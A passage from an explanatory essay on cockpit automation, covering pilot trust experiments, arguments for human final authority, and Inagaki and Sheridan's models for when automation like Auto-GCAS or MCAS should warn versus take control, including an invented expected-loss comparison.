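Nearly all this evidence comes from what pilots say, and a recent experiment casts doubt on how much that reveals about what they do. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) tested 17 US Army aviators, who averaged about 2,200 flying hours. In each of four five-minute trials, the aviators used a joystick and mouse to handle four tasks at once: tracking a target, managing resources, monitoring systems and answering communications. They could hand any task to the automation at any time, and the computer prompted them to do so if their performance dropped.

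The aviators rated their general trust in automation beforehand and their trust in this system after each trial. Those who trusted automation more in general also trusted this system more, but neither rating predicted how much of the time they used it. The automation's accuracy, which the researchers set at 70% in some trials and 90% in others, made no significant difference either.

The situation mattered more. The aviators were more likely to hand over tracking and resource management, which need continuous attention, than the other two tasks. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when they felt busier. Using the automation for an extra 10% of the time was associated with an improvement of about one point in their score, but they did not feel less busy.

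The experiment had only 17 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate link between trust and use. It also involved help with routine work, where nobody's life was at risk. Even so, a pilot's opinion of Auto-GCAS in an interview is probably a better guide to whether they will leave it switched on than to how they will use the controls when the aircraft suddenly rolls.

Researchers have recently begun to study trust more closely in flight. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025) is a case study of how trust changes during tests of an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026) looks at fighters in which an autopilot manoeuvres the aircraft while the pilot manages other combat tasks, and explores ways to help the pilot divide attention between the autopilot and those tasks. The pilot must monitor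 the automation continuously, so trusting it too much is a more immediate danger than with Auto-GCAS.

For systems that act only in an emergency, recorded behaviour would be more informative than another survey. An air force could count how often pilots switch Auto-GCAS off and compare how low they fly with and without it. In 2014, Koltai and colleagues proposed a similar experiment in which some pilots would fly a simulator with the chevrons and others without them, to test whether the chevrons changed how low pilots flew.

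## When the machine should have the final say

Even if every pilot trusted automation as much as it deserved, designers would still have to decide who has final authority. The traditional answer is the pilot, but Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, argue that this is right only in some situations. Toshiyuki Inagaki is a systems engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, and Thomas Sheridan, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, co-devised a widely used scale of automation.

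### The case for human final authority

The principle that people must keep final authority is part of human-centered automation, an approach closely associated with the NASA researcher Charles Billings. *Automation*, a chapter of the FAA's human factors design standard, requires automated systems to leave the user in command for two reasons taken from Billings. The user is ultimately responsible for the task, and automation can fail.

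Pilots' associations have held this position for decades. In *Automation of the Flight Path*, Oliver, Hoagland and Terhune (1982) wrote that the US Air Line Pilots Association would accept automation of flight-critical systems only if pilots had enough information to evaluate what the automation was doing and could take manual control. They cited automatic landing as a system that gave pilots too little information, a complaint that would also apply to the King Air's Autoland manual.

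In *Crew Awareness of and Authority over Systems Affecting Flight Path and Energy* (2025), IFALPA asks that pilots be able to disengage a malfunctioning system completely, simply and intuitively, without exceptional skill, alertness or strength. Auto-GCAS comes close to this standard with its paddle switch, but the Airbus protection that the Lufthansa crew removed by switching off air data equipment does not. According to African Pilot (2026), IFALPA and the European Cockpit Association want people to keep the final decision where artificial intelligence is involved too.

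The best argument for giving pilots the final say is that designers can't write rules for situations they haven't thought of. Nobody had predicted the F-16's deep stall, for example. The European Cockpit Association's *Safeguarding Pilot Authority as a Cornerstone of Air Transport Safety* makes this argument but offers no data on how often pilots succeed where automation fails.

Sensor faults are a related reason, because a program that receives only false data cannot detect the error, while a pilot can compare several instruments and may be able to look outside.

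The argument from responsibility is less conclusive. In a presentation on automation, the FAA (2020) reasons that if the pilot is responsible for safety, the design must let the pilot intervene. It is unfair to hold people responsible for something they could not change. But regulators could also avoid this unfairness by moving some responsibility to the manufacturer, as with accountability for Autoland. Inagaki and Sheridan add that formal authority is a poor reason to blame someone who had far too little time to use it.

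Billings himself did not treat the pilot's authority as absolute. He accepted that designers might restrict it if they had truly compelling reasons.

### A model of warning and acting

Inagaki and Sheridan take their examples from driving, but pilots make the same two kinds of mistake. One is failing to act, as when a driver doesn't brake after the car in front slows sharply, or an F-16 pilot doesn't pull up from a dive. The other is taking the wrong action, as when a driver changes lanes into the path of a faster car, or as the captain near Buffalo did when he pulled back instead of lowering the nose.

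In the braking example, a computer classifies the traffic situation as safe or unsafe. If the situation is unsafe and the driver is not braking, the computer either sounds a warning or applies the brakes.

Let U mean that the situation really is unsafe, and S that it is safe. NA means that the driver is taking no action. The same letters in quotation marks are the computer's classification, so *P*("U" | U) is the probability that it recognises a real danger. IA means that the driver initiates the necessary action after a warning. When there is real danger and the driver is doing nothing, the chances of preventing an accident are:

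*by braking automatically* = *P*("U" | U) × *P*("NA" | NA)

*by warning* = *P*("U" | U) × *P*("NA" | NA) × *P*(IA | warning)

Suppose the computer recognises 95% of dangers and 99% of missing responses. Automatic braking then prevents 94% of accidents. If 70% of drivers respond properly to a warning, the warning prevents 66%. (These figures are invented.)

The model assumes that the computer's two checks fail independently, so it multiplies their probabilities. It also assumes that the computer reliably brakes or warns when its checks call for it, and that automatic braking is always enough to prevent the accident. Under these assumptions, automatic braking always prevents at least as many accidents as a warning, whatever numbers one uses. The last assumption may not hold for an aircraft, which may already be too low for any recovery to work.

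Errors in a safe situation are harder to weigh. The chance of an inappropriate intervention is *P*("U" | S) × *P*("NA" | NA), whether the computer warns or brakes. But a false warning mostly annoys drivers and makes them distrust the system, while sudden braking on a clear road could cause a rear-end collision. Inagaki and Sheridan describe this difference without quantifying it.

For the lane change, they compare a warning with hard and soft protection. Hard protection, like the limits on an Airbus, ignores the driver's steering for a while. Soft protection, like the limits on a Boeing 777, makes the wheel stiffer, so it prevents an accident only if the driver gives up the manoeuvre. Hard protection prevents the most accidents, but when the computer is wrong it blocks a safe lane change that the driver could still make under soft protection by steering harder.

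Inagaki and Sheridan also describe driving-simulator experiments in which the computer never made a mistake. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept a hard block on changing lanes. They suggest that people may accept a machine doing something they have failed to do, but resent it stopping them from doing what they want. This might help explain why F-16 pilots came to trust Auto-GCAS while the Air Line Pilots Association's test team still preferred soft limits after flying the A330. But the two groups flew very different aircraft, so the comparison is only suggestive.

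### Deciding whether to stop a take-off

Inagaki's analysis of engine failure during take-off applies similar reasoning to a decision pilots actually face. Before each take-off, the crew calculate a decision speed, called V1, from the aircraft's weight, the runway length and other factors. If an engine fails below V1, the pilot should stop. At or above V1, the pilot should continue, take off on the remaining power and return for an emergency landing.

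The rule is simple, but the pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand it, decide, and pull back the throttles, according to Inagaki (2003) in *Adaptive Automation*. A burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms. When Inagaki published the original analysis in 2000, there were accidents every year in which aircraft ran off the runway after their crews stopped inappropriately.

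His model allows for a false alert from the engine sensor, and for a pilot who misunderstands the situation or hesitates over whether the alert is real. Wrong and late decisions have costs that vary with the situation. He calculated the expected loss once an alert has sounded, which is the average cost of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, and compared different ways of dividing authority. Neither full automation nor permanent human authority was best:

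- **Far below V1**, the pilot should decide. There is plenty of runway left, so checking the alert costs little.
- **Almost at V1**, the computer should decide if the pilot might hesitate. At 140 knots, each second of hesitation uses about 240 feet of runway.
- **Between the two**, the better choice depends on the circumstances.

This is a mathematical proof, so it applies only where the model's assumptions hold. In service, somebody would have to choose the aircraft speed at which authority passes to the computer, using probabilities and consequences that are hard to estimate. The change would also create a new mode, and a pilot who did not realise the computer had taken over might start braking while it was continuing the take-off.

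A clearer display is one alternative to a handover. The message "Engine failure" means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to interpret it. In *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999) found in experiments that a "Go" or "Abort" message was more effective. They call such advice time-fragile, because a correct "Abort" can become wrong a moment later. According to Inagaki, further experiments showed that decisions were less accurate with the better display alone than when authority passed between pilot and computer.

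Other laboratory experiments that Inagaki reviews had mixed results. In one, people managed resources more efficiently when they chose when to switch on the automation. In another, automation that switched itself on seemed more beneficial when workload could rise abruptly or unexpectedly. Tired participants were also less likely to switch it on when they should have. Emergencies are more like these last two cases, because people have less attention to spare for requesting help when they need it most.

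### Putting a cost on both kinds of error

A simple comparison can include the costs that Inagaki and Sheridan leave unquantified. It is an illustration made up for this purpose, not a published result. Suppose a system has just detected a danger, and a designer has to decide whether it should act or leave the response to the pilot. The quantities are:

- *p*, the chance that the danger is real when the system triggers
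- *s* and *h*, the chances that the machine and the pilot respectively avert a real danger
- *L*, the loss in a crash
- *c* and *f*, the expected costs of a false activation under machine and pilot control

The expected losses are then:

*machine acts* = *p* × (1 − *s*) × *L* + (1 − *p*) × *c*

*pilot acts* = *p* × (1 − *h*) × *L* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

Automatic action is better when its expected loss is lower, which happens when:

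*p* × *L* × (*s* − *h*) > (1 − *p*) × (*c* − *f*)

The left side is the benefit of giving the machine the final say when the danger is real, and the right side is the extra harm it does when there is no danger.

With the invented values *s* = 0.95, *h* = 0.60, *c* = 0.05*L* and *f* = 0.01*L*, the two sides are equal at *p* = 0.04/0.39, or about 0.10, so the machine should act if more than roughly one trigger in ten is real. Out of 1,000 triggers at that rate, about 100 are real dangers, and the machine loses 5 aircraft where pilots would lose 40. But the 900 false triggers do as much harm as losing 45 aircraft under the machine and 9 under the pilots, which almost exactly cancels the machine's advantage.

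A system can therefore be accurate enough to warn the pilot but not to take control. In the earlier invented example of a fleet making 10 million flights, only 1% of the most sensitive system's alarms were real. With the losses assumed here, that system should only warn the pilot. The two less sensitive systems, whose alarms were real 47% and 89% of the time, should take control.

*h* falls when the pilot has less time. In Landman's stall experiment, surprised pilots took an average of 4.12 seconds to make their first input, with a standard deviation of 1.08 seconds. If such times follow a normal distribution, we can estimate the share of pilots who would respond before a given deadline. The table uses that share as *h* and keeps the other values the same.

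| Time left to make a first input | Pilots who would make it (*h*) | Break-even *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 15% | 0.05 |
| 5 seconds | 79% | 0.20 |
| 6 seconds | 96% | None: the pilot should always respond |

Three extra seconds are enough to change whether the pilot or the machine should have the final say. The table overstates how well pilots would do, because many who start in time will make the wrong input. However, part of the delay comes from looking away.

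A disconnect that the pilot cannot find raises *c*, the cost of a false activation. If *c* rises from 0.05*L* to 0.30*L* and *h* is again 0.60, the break-even *p* rises from 0.10 to 0.45, so nearly half of all activations would have to be genuine to justify letting the machine act.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Hardly anyone has measured these inputs, and a wrong guess can reverse the result. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA assumed in its estimate that 99 crews in 100 would cope with a false MCAS activation. That corresponds to *c* = 0.01*L*, the same as *f* in the example, so automatic action would always be better. Of the three crews known to have faced the fault, two crashed. If that were the true rate, *c* would be about 0.67*L* and the break-even *p* about 0.65. Three flights are too few to establish a rate, but two crashes among them were reason enough to test the assumption.

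*h* should be the success rate of pilots who are still in danger when the system triggers. Pilots who notice the danger early will already have corrected it, so testing a random sample of pilots in a simulator would probably overestimate *h*.

The pilot's errors and the machine's may also share a cause. On the 737 MAX, one false reading caused both MCAS's error and the alerts that confused the crew. Engineers who measure crews' performance without such alerts, as Boeing did, will underestimate *c*. In the 2023 F-16 crash in South Korea, one electrical failure misled the pilot and disabled Auto-GCAS. Giving either the pilot or the machine final authority does not help if both have lost the same information.

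An override changes *s* as well as *c*. It lets a pilot stop an erroneous activation, but a disoriented pilot may use it to stop a correct one, as the Tyumen crew did by overpowering their stick pusher. Suppose an override reduces *c* from 0.30*L* to 0.05*L*, but pilots cancel one in five correct interventions and then crash. The machine's success rate *s* falls from 0.95 to 0.76. The override reduces total expected loss if *p* is below about 0.57. Above that, false activations are so rare that pilots cause more loss by cancelling correct interventions than they prevent by stopping false ones.

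In the 1985 China Airlines upset, the captain had the authority to take control from the autopilot but lacked the information to do so safely, and taking over made things worse. *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (Inagaki, 2005) describes how the Boeing 747's outer right engine failed at 41,000 feet. The autopilot compensated by lowering the left wing, but the pilots could not tell how much it was doing to keep the aircraft under control. When the captain disconnected it to fly by hand, the aircraft rolled right and dived. He regained control at 9,500 feet.

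### Designs between the extremes

Designers can divide authority between the pilot and the machine. Several arrangements keep most of the benefit of automatic action while reducing the harm from a mistake.

| Design | Why it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Act only at the last moment | The danger is more likely to be real, and the pilot has less chance of averting it alone | Little margin for errors in the data or the recovery |
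| Limit how far the machine can move the controls | The pilot can overcome a wrong command | The machine may be too weak to avert a real danger |
| Allow one activation per event | Wrong commands cannot build up | No second attempt if the danger persists |
| Act unless the pilot vetoes it | Works for an unconscious pilot and respects an alert one | Needs time for the veto |

Auto-GCAS acts at the last moment. The redesigned MCAS combines limited authority with a single activation.

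Limited authority works only if the pilot's input stops or outweighs the machine's. In 1994 the pilot of an Airbus A300-600R approaching Nagoya, Japan, accidentally selected the autopilot's go-around mode, which abandons the landing and climbs. He knew the mode was active but did not cancel it properly, and pushed the nose down to continue the landing. The autopilot countered his elevator input by moving the stabilizer to raise the nose. Inagaki explains that the program treated the pilot's force as a disturbance to correct. The opposing inputs grew until the aircraft stalled and crashed. An override is safer if it cancels the automation than if it leaves the pilot working against it.

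The veto is level 6 on Sheridan's ten-level scale. At level 5 the computer acts only if a person approves, and at level 7, which most of the F-16 test pilots accepted, it acts and then informs the person. Inagaki considers that the principle of human final authority holds only up to level 5. In simulations he cites of an emergency procedure at a nuclear power plant, level 6 gave the shortest expected completion time, but level 7 put the least mental load on the operator.

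A veto suits Autoland, whose built-in delay gives people time to cancel it, but a veto is much less useful close to the ground. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour*, makes this point about emergency braking in cars, where a driver would have to notice that the system was behaving wrongly, decide to intervene and do so within a few seconds. He recommends that the system first improve the driver's understanding of the situation, then warn the driver, and take control only if the driver does not respond or little time is left.

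*Inverting the Human/Automation Equation to Support Situation Awareness* (Kirlik, Ackerman and colleagues, 2015) proposes reversing the usual roles in the cockpit, so that the pilot flies while the automation monitors the pilot and steps in when necessary. This should keep the pilot practised and aware of what the aircraft is doing, but the automation still needs a reliable way to recognise when the pilot needs help.

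A machine can also have full authority over one narrow action. The crew of the Boeing 757 that crashed near Cali applied maximum thrust to escape the terrain but forgot to retract the speed brakes, panels on the wings that slow the aircraft. Inagaki argues that automatic retraction could have prevented the crash. A pilot would be unlikely to want maximum thrust and speed brakes at the same time, so the computer could safely follow the more recent command. An unnecessary retraction would do little harm, and the pilot would still be flying the aircraft.
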